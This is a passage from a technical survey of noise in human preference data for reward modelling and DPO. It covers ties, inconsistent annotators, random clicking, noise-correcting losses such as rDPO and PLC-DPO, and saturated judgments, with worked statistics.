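Another option is to let annotators declare ties and then discard them. Whether this is better depends on how ties arise. The table shows the gap a Bradley–Terry model would estimate from unlimited labels, with the same α and ν as before.

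| True gap | Rao–Kupper, ties as coin flips | Rao–Kupper, ties discarded | Davidson, ties as coin flips | Davidson, ties discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 1.47 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.61 | 2.80 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 3.51 | 5.05 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

If annotators follow Davidson's model, discarding ties causes no bias, and resolving them by coin flip halves every reward gap. Halving only changes the scale, so a developer could compensate by adjusting the penalty β in the reinforcement learning step. Under the Rao–Kupper model, discarding ties exaggerates the gaps. Neither procedure changes all gaps by the same factor under this model, so no single adjustment of β would correct them.

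All this assumes that annotators choose at random when they would have preferred to declare a tie, but they might instead follow a faint impression. In the Rao–Kupper model, a perceived gap below the threshold still has a sign. If annotators forced to choose followed that sign, the first response would win with probability σ(Δ), and the ordinary Bradley–Terry model would be exactly right.

Liu, Ge and Zhu also tried removing the bias during training. They had to assume a value for α, since a dataset without ties doesn't show how often annotators would have declared one. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with exp(α) set to 5, their correction raised the test accuracy of a very small language model, Pythia-160M, from 53% to 60%. Removing the bias shouldn't by itself improve accuracy, because the bias doesn't change the order of any two responses, so the gain more likely comes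 from some other effect of the correction on training. With a larger model, Pythia-2.8B, two AI judges preferred the corrected version's answers to ordinary DPO's in 56% and 54% of the comparisons that had a winner.

### Training with declared ties

Developers who collect ties or weak preferences often throw them away. The Llama 3 team, for example, trained with DPO only on pairs where annotators had rated one response "better" or "significantly better". Chen, Yang and colleagues tested whether this is wasteful, using two translation tasks and one summarisation task.

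For Chinese–English translation, they had the language model BLOOMZ-mt-7b write 32 translations of each sentence and scored them with an automatic metric. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair. They used the same method for French–English translation. For summarisation, they took an existing dataset of human comparisons and used a DPO-trained model to find the pairs with the smallest implicit reward gaps, about 15% of the total.

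Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO, with the marginally better response labelled as the winner, made the models worse, so developers' practice of removing ties was sensible for DPO. The researchers then replaced the Bradley–Terry link with the Rao–Kupper or Davidson model and labelled the ties as ties. The resulting models performed about as well as models trained with DPO on clear pairs alone, and stayed closer to the reference model. On a tied pair, these methods push the implicit reward gap towards zero, whereas DPO always pushes it in favour of the supposed winner.

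The models differed most clearly on new near ties. DPO trained only on clear pairs gave most tied pairs a preference probability close to 0 or 1. Its reward gaps on them had a standard deviation of 13.2 at β = 0.1, compared with 1.3 for the Rao–Kupper version trained with ties. When the researchers used the gaps to sort new pairs into wins and ties, the Rao–Kupper version was right 73% of the time, while DPO trained on clear pairs was right 60% of the time and recognised only a third of the ties.

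In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) also report better results than DPO in translation and mathematical reasoning. According to Chen's conference slides, "tie" meant something different in each experiment. In translation, two outputs were tied if different metrics ranked them differently. In GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a tie was a random pair from eight correct solutions. Two correct solutions are nearly equal for the purpose of the task, but translations that metrics rank differently may differ a great deal, with strengths that one metric rewards and another doesn't.

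*TODO* is a similar method with a Rao–Kupper link. Guo, Yin and colleagues (2025) used it to train Mistral-7B and Llama 3-8B on UltraFeedback, counting two responses as tied if GPT-4 had given them the same quality score. They also trained Mistral-7B on human votes from Chatbot Arena. The table compares TODO with DPO on Mistral-7B. Each cell gives the accuracy on test pairs, then the score on MT-Bench, where GPT-4 marks answers to open-ended questions.

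| Method | UltraFeedback, no ties | UltraFeedback, 20% ties | Chatbot Arena, no ties | Chatbot Arena, 17% ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 76.4% / 5.94 | 75.0% / 5.55 | 77.5% / 5.50 | 76.3% / 5.71 |
| TODO | 77.2% / 5.85 | 76.4% / 5.96 | 76.8% / 5.52 | 78.5% / 5.83 |

TODO beat DPO whenever the data included ties. It is less clear whether the ties helped, since adding them lowered TODO's accuracy on UltraFeedback and raised it on Chatbot Arena. The UltraFeedback test set had 1,500 pairs, which gives each accuracy a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points, so the differences of 0.8 to 1.4 points on that set could be due to chance. SimPO, another variant of DPO, had the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback, 77.8%, with no ties in its data.

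Guo and colleagues also averaged the scores on six benchmarks of reasoning and knowledge. On this average, TODO's biggest advantage over DPO was 71.0 against 66.2, on Mistral-7B trained on data without ties. With 20% ties, the scores were 71.2 and 70.8. Without ties, the methods differ only in that TODO subtracts a margin α from the reward gap, so the margin must account for the advantage.

A simpler approach leaves the Bradley–Terry model alone and records a tie as half a win for each response. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extend this to finer grades, so that "slightly better" might count as 0.75 of a win. A tie then adds

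−½ log σ(Δ) − ½ log σ(−Δ)

to the loss, which is lowest when the gap is zero. This is also the average loss from a coin flip. Half-wins therefore remove the random noise of coin flips but lead to the same estimate with unlimited data, including any bias.

Liu, Pan and colleagues would not call the gap a bias. They assume that the average label equals the share of people who prefer the first response, and that the reward model should learn this share. They argue that the Rao–Kupper model is unnecessarily complicated because it has an extra parameter to tune and a reward model doesn't need to predict ties. Liu, Ge and Zhu instead assume that the true reward is the one in the Rao–Kupper formula. The two groups therefore disagree about what the gap means, and collecting more forced choices could not settle the disagreement.

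To compare grading systems, Liu, Pan and colleagues used a large reward model in place of annotators to generate labels that satisfied their assumption. They trained small reward models on these labels and tested them on RewardBench, a standard test set. Llama-3.2-1B reached 76.7% accuracy with two grades, 80.2% when a tie was possible and 81.0% with five grades. Gemma-2-2b reached 82.4%, 85.8% and 85.8%. The differences were less than half a percentage point on new pairs from the training distribution.

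A second experiment fixed the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear trend between 0% and 75% ties. With only ties, it fell below 50% for both models, because giving every response the same reward fits such data perfectly. But ties brought the predicted probabilities much closer to the true simulated ones. For Llama, the loss measured against those true probabilities fell from 1.04 with no ties to 0.33 with 25% ties.

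Ties thus seem to help more with the size of reward gaps than with their order, which fits the overconfidence that Chen, Yang and colleagues found in DPO. But there is little evidence about ties declared by people, because in nearly all of these experiments a metric or another model decided which pairs were tied. The choice of labeller matters a lot. When Liu, Ge and Zhu asked two language models to find ties in the same dataset of more than 160,000 pairs, Llama 3 found 847 and Qwen2 found 3,553.

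### Does a draw mean that two responses are equal?

Users of chatbot arenas often declare ties. In *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied three arena datasets, covering text chat, search and images, in which 30–40% of votes were draws. Rating systems usually treat a draw as evidence that two chatbots are equally strong and move their ratings closer together. The researchers tested this assumption by predicting each vote from the ratings so far, with and without updates after draws.

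Ignoring draws improved predictions by roughly 1–3% in relative terms, even though the votes to be predicted still included draws. For Bradley–Terry ratings in the search dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Leaving out the same number of votes at random made almost no difference, so the gain didn't come from using fewer votes.

Draws were more closely related to the query than to the chatbots' ratings. GPT-4.1 scored the difficulty and subjectivity of 3,000 queries from 0 to 5. Draws were 37% more likely on queries that scored 0 for difficulty and 35% more likely on those that scored 0 for subjectivity. The gap between the two chatbots' ratings made hardly any difference, except that draws were slightly rarer among the 10% of votes with the largest gaps.

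The link between ratings and draws could be weak even if the Rao–Kupper model were correct. A difference of 100 Elo points, the usual unit for these ratings, corresponds to a gap of only 0.58. If equally rated chatbots draw 35% of the time, the model predicts that chatbots 100 points apart draw 33% of the time. Closeness in rating would therefore be a poor predictor of draws unless many of the chatbots differ by much more than 100 points.

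There is also a good reason not to apply the result to reward models. Tang and colleagues tested whether a draw indicates that two chatbots are equally strong, but reward model training depends on whether two responses are equally good. If a strong and a weak chatbot both name the right capital city, a draw correctly rates their answers as equal even though the chatbots are not. If users declare draws when the answers are equally good, draws should be more common on easy, objective queries. They are, but only modestly, and many draws occur on other queries. Some of those may come from users who couldn't judge the answers or didn't read them, and the votes alone don't distinguish these cases from equally good answers.

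### Annotators who contradict themselves

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for missing opinions by checking whether annotators gave similar scores when they saw the same or similar material again. They used two datasets that contain scores instead of pairwise choices. PRISM contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms contains ratings of how harmful a prompt is. They counted two ratings by the same person as inconsistent if the scores were at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 20% of 683 similar pairs were inconsistent, compared with 36% of 673 in PluriHarms.

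In 44 of the inconsistent PRISM cases, the annotator rated exactly the same prompt and response from the same model more than once. One person saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?" on three occasions and scored it 10, 50 and 100. Another scored a correct explanation of geocaching's rules 89 and then 15. The researchers classified 25 of the 44 cases (57%) as non-attitudes because the content gave no plausible basis for such different scores.

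This 57% is a share of cases they had already selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't directly measure how common non-attitudes are in PRISM. The 25 cases are less than 4% of all 683 similar pairs.

The researchers classified another 14 cases as constructed preferences. In one, an annotator gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The answer could be seen as either balanced or evasive. Four cases looked like mistakes, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had only repeated the prompt. Only one looked like a genuine opinion that was still forming. Ghafouri and colleagues found that every inconsistency on generic content was a non-attitude, but this follows largely from their definition, which uses the content to separate non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

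Another possible explanation for the greeting scores is that nothing about a routine greeting determines where it belongs on a 100-point scale. Someone who thinks all polite greetings are equally good could score one 10, 50 or 100 and still declare a tie between any two of them every time. Their opinion would be stable, and only the number they chose to express it would be random. Pairwise labels avoid this problem, so the PRISM result doesn't show how often pairwise labels are non-attitudes.

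In three pairs of PluriHarms prompts that asked for the same thing in different words, 17% of annotators' ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In four other pairs, where one prompt was clearly more harmful, 8% of ratings put the two in the wrong order by more than 15 points. These percentages come from only seven pairs and could easily change with other prompts.

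Ghafouri and colleagues argue that different kinds of response need different treatment. They say developers should exclude non-attitudes, improve the questions that produce constructed preferences, and fix the interface or screen annotators when ratings reflect mistakes. One objection is that existing methods can already handle these responses by giving each annotator their own reliability, or each item its own effect, and treating the inconsistency as noise. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but a single noise distribution doesn't show which treatment is needed.

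That reply works against a model with a single noise distribution, but a richer model could treat some labels as coin flips and others as informative. Fitting the richer model would require data that distinguishes the two kinds of label, such as repeated items or a "don't know" option, and few preference datasets have either. The objection and the reply are therefore both reasons to collect such data.

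Ghafouri and colleagues also reply that the inconsistency is not symmetric noise. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half. Removing highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Standard noise models would not predict this. But the scale could cause part of the pattern, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues also leave open whether removing these annotators would improve the reward model.

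Inattention may well explain some of the annotators' contradictions, including a few that Ghafouri and colleagues classified as non-attitudes, but it can't explain all of them. Ghafouri and colleagues note that inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks and rate unambiguous items consistently, and that the inconsistencies vary with the wording and type of prompt.

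## Random clicking

A tired or hurried annotator may click without reading either response, and the resulting label looks the same as one chosen carefully. A dataset with many such labels can still show which responses are better, but it makes the differences in quality look smaller than they are.

The usual model assumes that a share ε of the labels are tosses of a fair coin and that the rest follow the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of choosing the first response is then

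p = (1 − ε)σ(Δ) + ε/2

where ε is the random-click rate. The last term is ε/2 because half of the random clicks land on the first response by luck. If ε is 0.2, annotators choose the better response at most 90% of the time, however large the gap. In an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, 90% corresponds to a gap of log 9, or about 2.2, so the model never reports a larger one.

The table uses ε = 0.2. The fitted gap is what an ordinary Bradley–Terry model would estimate from unlimited labels on that pair. The last column compares the Fisher information in one label with its value when nobody clicks at random.

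| True gap | Choice probability, no random clicks | Choice probability, ε = 0.2 | Fitted gap | Information left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 | 64% |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.685 | 0.78 | 58% |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.805 | 1.42 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.886 | 2.05 | 11% |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.898 | 2.18 | 2% |

The fitted gaps are in the right order, but they shrink unevenly. Very small gaps shrink by a fifth and a gap of 4 shrinks by about half, so rescaling the rewards would not correct them.

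### Lapses in psychophysics

The formula comes from psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli. Even careful observers sometimes blink or lose attention and get an easy trial wrong. In 2001, Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, wrote the probability of a correct answer in a two-way choice as

0.5 + (0.5 − λ)G(x)

where G rises from 0 to 1 as the stimulus x gets stronger, and λ is the *lapse rate*, the share of wrong answers that remains however strong the stimulus is. Replacing G with 2σ(Δ) − 1 gives the random-click formula, with λ = ε/2. A random-click rate of 0.2 is therefore a lapse rate of 0.1. Wichmann and Hill thought that an observer with a lapse rate above 0.06 needed encouragement or possibly replacing.

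Ignoring lapses can badly distort a fitted curve. In one example, an observer answers the first 49 trials with the strongest stimulus correctly, then blinks on the 50th and guesses wrong. That one mistake cuts the fitted slope from 1.05 to 0.56 if the curve has to reach 100%, but hardly changes it if the curve can level off slightly lower. The example is extreme because the last stimulus is much stronger than the others, but in simulations with lapse rates of up to 5%, ignoring lapses still made the slope up to 30% too low. More trials narrowed the confidence interval without reducing this bias.

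Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, brought the idea into reward learning. They asked people to choose between short video clips of simulated robots or Atari games, and assumed a 10% chance that the answer was random, because people keep making some errors even when the difference in reward is extreme. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) points out that they did not explain why they chose 10%, and instead fits the rate to the data. This works only if the data include pairs with an obvious winner or some other check on attention.

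Random clicking differs from careless reading. A careless reader might respond to only half of the reward gap, choosing the better response with probability σ(Δ/2). At a gap of 4, this reader picks the better response 88% of the time, almost the same as in the table. At a gap of 8, the reader is right 98% of the time, but with random clicking the figure is only 90%.

### Why easy pairs lose the most information

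Information about the size of a large reward gap comes from the rare cases where annotators pick the worse response. At a gap of 4, careful annotators do this about 18 times in 1,000, and at a gap of 6 only about 2 times. The difference is easy to see, because chance typically moves the larger count by about 4.

With ε = 0.2, random clicks add about 100 upsets. The expected total is 114 at a gap of 4 and 102 at a gap of 6, and chance moves either total by about 10. The upsets that distinguish the two gaps still occur, but random clicks produce far more.

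At a near tie, careful annotators already split almost evenly, so random clicks barely change the variance of the labels. But they reduce the slope of the link function to 80% of its former value, and because Fisher information scales with the square of the slope, it falls to 64%.

Random clicking affects finding the better response much less than measuring the reward gap. To be right at least 95% of the time, a majority vote needs 3 labels instead of 1 at a gap of 4, 19 instead of 11 at a gap of 1, and about 1,700 instead of 1,100 at a gap of 0.1.

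### A few careless annotators or many

The same random-click rate can arise in different ways. Every annotator might click at random a fifth of the time, or a fifth of the annotators might do so all the time while the rest read carefully. If the dataset doesn't record who produced each label, and each pair has only one label, the two cases look the same.

If the developer can find and remove the careless fifth of the labels, the remaining 80% are as informative as ever. This preserves 80% of the original information, compared with 64% at small gaps and 11% at a gap of 4 when the careless labels are left in. The fitted gaps are also no longer too small.

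Annotators probably differ a lot. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024) simulated crowds with error rates mostly between 15% and 40%, chosen to resemble the 12% to 37% that an earlier study found among people. These error rates can't be converted directly into random-click rates, because careful annotators also sometimes pick the worse response when the two are close in quality.

A developer can also keep every annotator and estimate how reliable each one is. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) explains that Crowd-BT, a method from 2013, does this with one weight per annotator. The weight makes labels from careless annotators count for less.

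### Coin tosses and habits

Some people who don't read the responses might always click the left one or the longer one instead of choosing at random. Random clicks shrink the fitted rewards, but a habit like this can add a fitted reward that doesn't reflect a real preference.

Suppose 20% of labels come from people who always choose the longer response, and the other annotators don't care about length. If two responses are equally good, the longer one wins 60% of the time, and its fitted reward is 0.41 higher. The longer response gets the higher fitted reward unless its true reward is lower by more than 0.51. This habit can therefore reverse the order of two responses, whereas random clicking never does with unlimited labels. In the idealised reinforcement learning step with β = 0.1, a false gap of 0.41 multiplies the odds of the longer response over the shorter one by about 58.

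A habit of clicking on the left is easier to deal with. If the developer randomises the order, each response appears on the left half the time, and the habit has the same average effect as a coin toss. If the developer also records the order, a model can allow for a known left habit. At a gap of 4, such a model keeps 43% of the information, compared with 11% for coin tosses. When the better response is on the left, anyone who picks the other one must have read both responses.

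Randomising the order of the responses doesn't remove length bias, because the longer response is longer in either position. The developer could compare responses of similar length, or include length in the fitted model and leave its contribution out of the reward. But leaving it out also removes any real value that careful annotators place on longer answers.

Psychologists have a similar problem interpreting errors on easy trials. *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, a study with rats, attributes some of these errors to the influence of earlier trials. It fits separate error rates for the left and right ends of the psychometric curve, which should be equal if the errors come from choosing sides at random with equal probability, but not if they come from a constant habit of choosing left.

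Annotators can also tire as they work, which raises ε if it only leads to more random clicks. But *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that prolonged stress could change what annotators prefer, for example by making them favour responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If many annotators work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction, and collecting more labels would not remove the bias.

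In one example, 20% of labels come from annotators under strain, who are 15 percentage points more likely to choose a certain kind of response. This shifts an even split to 53% versus 47%, which adds a false reward gap of 0.12. Correlated judgments would also make the average less precise. With 1,000 annotators in groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the average is as precise as one from about 48 independent annotators.

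These numbers are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose definitions, predictions and a way to audit models, but they don't measure whether the shift occurs. The evidence they cite on psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, not from comparing chatbot responses. Their planned pilot would test whether the proposed style of response is measurable in three versions of one language model. The pilot could not show that annotators' stress caused that style, because that would require records of individual annotators or a controlled experiment.

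### Random votes on a chatbot leaderboard

Visitors to a chatbot arena use the chatbots for free and have little reason to vote carefully. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, tested how much careless voting could affect the rankings. They took about 55,000 votes on 64 chatbots from Chatbot Arena, replaced some with random votes, and checked how the ranks of three chatbots changed.

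| Chatbot | Original rank | 1% random | 5% random | 10% random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 21 | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 39 | 39 | 41 | 34 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.2 | 36 | 38 | 38 | 41 |

With 10% random votes, two of the three chatbots moved five places, one up and the other down. Random votes favour no chatbot, so these moves probably happened because there were too few votes on closely ranked models. The three chatbots together appear in less than 10% of the data. With many more votes, the order should be much more stable.

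The experiment shows the effect of adding 10% random votes, but not how many the arena already has. It assumes that all the original votes were sincere, and Zhao and colleagues say there is no way to estimate how many were not. When they instead gave 10% of the votes to a target chatbot, as a dishonest developer might, each of the three chatbots rose by at least four places. Like a habit, those votes consistently push the ranking in one direction, so more data wouldn't cancel their effect.

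Zhao and colleagues call random votes from unmotivated users *apathetic*, and distinguish them from *arbitrary* votes by people who try their best on a question with no clear standard. To study arbitrary votes, they asked four committed computer science students to judge answers to questions such as how to improve the education system. The students considered five aspects separately, including reasoning and writing style, and could take as long as they liked. Their agreement beyond chance was still low, from slightly below 0 to 0.27, where 1 is perfect agreement.

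A single apathetic vote usually looks the same as an arbitrary one, so removing everyone who disagrees with the majority would remove sincere voters too. Zhao and colleagues argue that arbitrary votes are useful, because an even split may show that two chatbots handle a question about equally well. They suggest looking for apathetic users rather than apathetic votes, by checking whether a person's votes imply a ranking of chatbots similar to other people's.

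### Losses that correct for noise

If developers know roughly how many labels are random, they can allow for this in training. Most tests of such methods use swapped labels instead of random clicks. Researchers exchange the chosen and rejected responses in a random share η of pairs, which makes the choice probability

(1 − η)σ(Δ) + η(1 − σ(Δ)) = (1 − 2η)σ(Δ) + η

This is the random-click formula with ε = 2η. Swapping 10% of labels has the same effect as 20% random clicks, because half of the random clicks match what a careful annotator would have chosen.

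There are several ways to use a known η:

- **cDPO** mixes the ordinary DPO loss for the recorded label with the loss for the opposite label, in proportions 1 − η and η.
- **rDPO** *subtracts* the opposite loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the formula as [(1 − η)L(chosen, rejected) − ηL(rejected, chosen)] / (1 − 2η), where L is the ordinary loss. Averaged over random swaps, this equals the loss on clean labels.
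- **The mixture loss** puts the noise into the link function. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, use −log[(exp(Δ) + a) / (exp(Δ) + 1)], with a = η/(1 − η). Apart from a constant, this is the negative log of the random-click probability.

The table compares them with η = 0.1. The last column shows how strongly a label pushes the two rewards apart when the model gives the chosen response a reward 4 lower than the rejected one.

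| Loss | Fitted gap when the true gap is 4 | Force of a strongly contradicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 2.05 | 0.98 |
| cDPO | 1.44 | 0.88 |
| rDPO | 4.00 | 1.11 |
| Mixture | 4.00 | 0.12 |

cDPO makes the model less confident but shrinks the gaps further. rDPO and the mixture loss both recover the true gap with unlimited labels, but they treat individual labels very differently. Under the mixture loss, a label that strongly contradicts the model is probably noise and has little influence. Under rDPO it has even more influence than under ordinary DPO. rDPO also keeps pushing the responses apart however large the gap already is, which is risky when each pair has only one label.

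No correction restores the lost information. Wang and colleagues give a formula that converts an ordinary fitted gap into a corrected one. With η = 0.1, it converts a gap of 2.05 to about 4.0 and a gap of 2.10 to about 4.5, so a small error in the fitted gap becomes a much larger error in the corrected one.

The true η is usually unknown, so Wang and colleagues treat a as a setting to tune. They prove that setting it too high does no harm if annotators without noise would always choose the better response. This result covers the order of the responses but not the size of the reward gaps between them. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and no labels are random, assuming η = 0.1 turns a true gap of 2 into 3.7 and any gap above 2.2 into infinity.

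The noise rate may also vary between pairs, for example because annotators skim long responses. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) therefore gives each pair its own probability of a swapped label. According to Luo and colleagues, the method predicts this probability from features of the pair and recovers the right answer only if that prediction model is correct.

### Correcting individual labels with PLC-DPO

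Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, go further and try to work out which labels are wrong. Their method doesn't estimate an overall noise rate. For each pair, it takes the language model's current implicit reward gap in favour of the recorded winner, subtracts a running average over recent pairs, and divides by their standard deviation. From the result, z, it calculates three weights that sum to one:

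- The *clean* weight grows with z and trains the model on the label as recorded.
- The *flip* weight grows as z becomes more negative and trains it on the opposite label.
- The *tie* weight is relatively large when z is near zero and pushes the reward gap towards zero.

Training starts with ordinary DPO because the model has learned little about the preferences at that point. The corrections begin after the first 7% of training and are stronger when one of the three weights is clearly larger than the other two.

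Cho and colleagues swapped 5% to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback and trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on the original labels, judged by a reward model on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark. ROPO, a rival method, can discard suspicious pairs but not reverse them.

| Labels swapped | Equivalent random-click rate | PLC-DPO | ROPO |
|---|---|---|---|
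| 0% | 0% | 66.9% | 58.8% |
| 5% | 10% | 66.9% | 55.6% |
| 10% | 20% | 65.6% | 55.0% |
| 20% | 40% | 71.3% | 65.0% |
| 30% | 60% | 61.9% | 56.9% |

PLC-DPO performed well even when 30% of labels were wrong. But it did just as well before any labels were swapped, so much of its advantage may not come from correcting swapped labels. With only 80 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. On MT-Bench, the same model trained on the original labels won only 42.5% of comparisons.

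On two other datasets, the benefit depended more clearly on noise. With the larger Qwen2.5-7B, PLC-DPO was about level with DPO on the original labels, winning 50.0% and 50.9% of comparisons. With 30% of labels swapped, it won 72.3% and 69.5% against DPO trained on the same corrupted data. ROPO came close, with 69.3% and 68.7%.

It is less clear that PLC-DPO finds the right labels to correct. With 20% of labels swapped at random, the average flip weight was 0.47 for swapped pairs and 0.20 for the others. But in a test that swapped 5% of labels, on hard pairs, the average was 0.07 for swapped pairs and 0.28 for the others, although swapped pairs should have the higher weight. One possible reason is that some of the other pairs already had wrong labels. Another is that z measures the gap relative to the average. If the average gap is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a gap of 1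 has a z of −1 and may get a large flip weight, even though the model's ranking matches its label.

Having only one label per pair also limits how well any method can detect swapped labels. Suppose 10% of labels are swapped and the true rewards are known. A label that favors the worse response has an 86% probability of having been swapped if the reward gap is 4, but only 23% if the gap is 1, because careful annotators often pick the worse response at that gap. Luo and colleagues prove that finding every swapped label among n pairs requires gaps that grow with log n. Random clicks are therefore easiest to detect on pairs with large gaps, where they also destroy the most information.

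Luo and colleagues' own method, RW-DPO, gives each label a weight from 0 to 1, with 1 for a reliable label, ½ for an uninformative one and 0 for a reversed one. Any label that the model agrees with keeps a weight of 1. When they used RW-DPO to train a language model with 10% to 30% of labels swapped, the model's win rate did not fall as the share of swapped labels rose, and it matched the win rate of the strongest recent competing method.

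Both methods use the model's own rewards to assess labels, so they are unlikely to correct a habit that many annotators share. If enough annotators always chose the longer response, the model would learn to favour length. It would then classify their labels as reliable and some careful annotators' labels as mistakes.

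## Saturated judgments

If an annotator always picks the better of two responses, one label is enough to rank them, but no number of labels would show how much better one is than the other.

A judgment is *saturated* when a larger reward gap would hardly change it. It usually falls on a flat end of the link function. This can happen because the true gap is large, as between a correct answer and gibberish, or because the judge is nearly deterministic and picks a slightly better response as reliably as a much better one.

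A rating scale can also saturate, but the result is a tie instead of a near-certain choice. Suppose one response deserves a 9 and another a 6, but the scale stops at 5. Both get a 5, and a developer who turns the ratings into preference labels records a tie, which implies a reward gap of zero. If 20 annotators instead compare the two responses directly and all prefer the better one, the fitted gap is infinite. Davenport, Plan and colleagues (2012) raise the same problem with film ratings in *1-Bit Matrix Completion*, asking why a film rated 5 could not have a true rating of 6, 7 or 10.

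### When every label agrees

If one response wins all 20 comparisons, the likelihood is σ(Δ)²⁰, where Δ is the reward gap between the two responses. The likelihood is 0.08 at a gap of 2, 0.70 at a gap of 4 and 0.95 at a gap of 6. It keeps rising towards 1 as the gap grows, so no finite gap maximises it.

Unanimous labels do rule out small gaps. After 20 straight wins, the 95% lower bound on the gap Δ is 1.8, the value at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time (σ(Δ)²⁰ = 0.05, so the choice probability σ(Δ) is 0.861). There is no upper bound. With 100 wins out of 100, the lower bound rises to 3.5. A single label, which is all that most pairs get, rules out only gaps below −2.9. One loss in 20 makes the estimate of the gap finite, at 2.9.

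The same thing can happen to a whole dataset. A Bradley–Terry model is a form of logistic regression. Albert and Anderson worked out in 1984 when logistic regression has infinite estimates, and *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) summarises their result. Preference data are *completely separated* if some set of weights gives the chosen response a higher reward than the rejected one in every pair. Doubling those weights doubles every gap and makes every label more probable, so no finite weights give the best fit. In *quasi-complete separation*, the weights rank no pair in the wrong order but give both responses the same reward in some pairs. Some estimates are then infinite and others may be finite.

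*The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* (Butler and Whelan, 2000) describes a simple test for models that give each item its own score. The estimates are all finite unless the items can be divided into two groups, one of which won every comparison against the other. Suppose response A beats B 20 times out of 20, while B and C split their 20 comparisons evenly. The fitted gap between B and C is zero, and A is infinitely far ahead of both. If C then beats A once, all the gaps become finite.

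Most responses in a reward model's training data appear in only one comparison, so giving each response its own free reward would separate nearly every pair. Shared features prevent this only as long as the labels conflict with one another, and a network flexible enough to fit every training label separates the pairs again.

Software doesn't always reveal the problem. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a Bradley–Terry model to 262 basketball games from the start of the 2014–15 NBA season, in which the Philadelphia 76ers lost all 17 of theirs. A standard program put the 76ers 19.24 below the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. Both numbers should be infinite. Someone who took them literally would find no significant difference between a team with no wins and one with 13 wins in 17 games. *Bounded-memory adjusted scores estimation in generalized linear models with large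 data sets* (2023) reports infinite estimates even with about 5.5 million observations.

The usual solution is to add a prior or a penalty on large rewards, but that choice determines the size of the gap. For 20 wins out of 20, a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, 3 or 10 gives a most probable gap of 2.1, 3.8 or 5.8, respectively. The penalty that Kosmidis and Firth study always gives finite estimates. For a single pair, it amounts to adding half a win for each side, which makes the gap log(20.5/0.5), or 3.7. The labels are compatible with all four numbers. Stopping training early also keeps the gap finite, but its size is just as arbitrary.

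### Why some noise is necessary

For a judge with no noise, the link function is a step, with a choice probability of 0 for negative reward gaps and 1 for positive ones. If three responses have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, the judge produces the same labels as if the rewards were 100, 0.2 and 0.1. Any change to the rewards that preserves their order fits direct comparisons equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) distinguishes these noiseless comparisons, which reveal the order of rewards, from noisy ones, which can reveal the size of the gaps.

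Shared features can partly make up for this. If a noiseless judge prefers one extra point of accuracy to 1.9 extra points of warmth, but not to 2.1, accuracy is worth about twice as much as warmth. But the judge's choices would be the same if both weights were ten times larger.

Davenport and colleagues found that noise helps in a related problem, where the goal is to fill in a table of numbers after seeing only whether a sample of its entries are positive or negative. Without noise, very different tables produce identical observations. Adding a suitable amount of random noise before each observation makes larger numbers come out positive more often, and the researchers could then sometimes recover the table as accurately as from exact values. They compare this to dithering, the practice of adding noise to a signal before rounding it.

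Too much noise also makes the reward gap harder to measure. Suppose the choice probability is σ(Δ/s), where Δ is the reward gap and s is the amount of noise, and the true gap is 4. Measuring it with a standard error of 0.4 takes about 4,700 labels if s is 0.5, 230 if s is 1.7, and 2,600 if s is 10.

These figures assume that s is known, but preference labels don't reveal it. Suppose two judges both value responses A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, but the second has a quarter of the first one's noise. The table also includes a judge with no noise.

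| Comparison | True gap | s = 1 | s = 0.25 | No noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 2 | 88.1% | 99.97% | 100% |
| B over C | 1 | 73.1% | 98.2% | 100% |
| A over C | 3 | 95.3% | 99.9994% | 100% |

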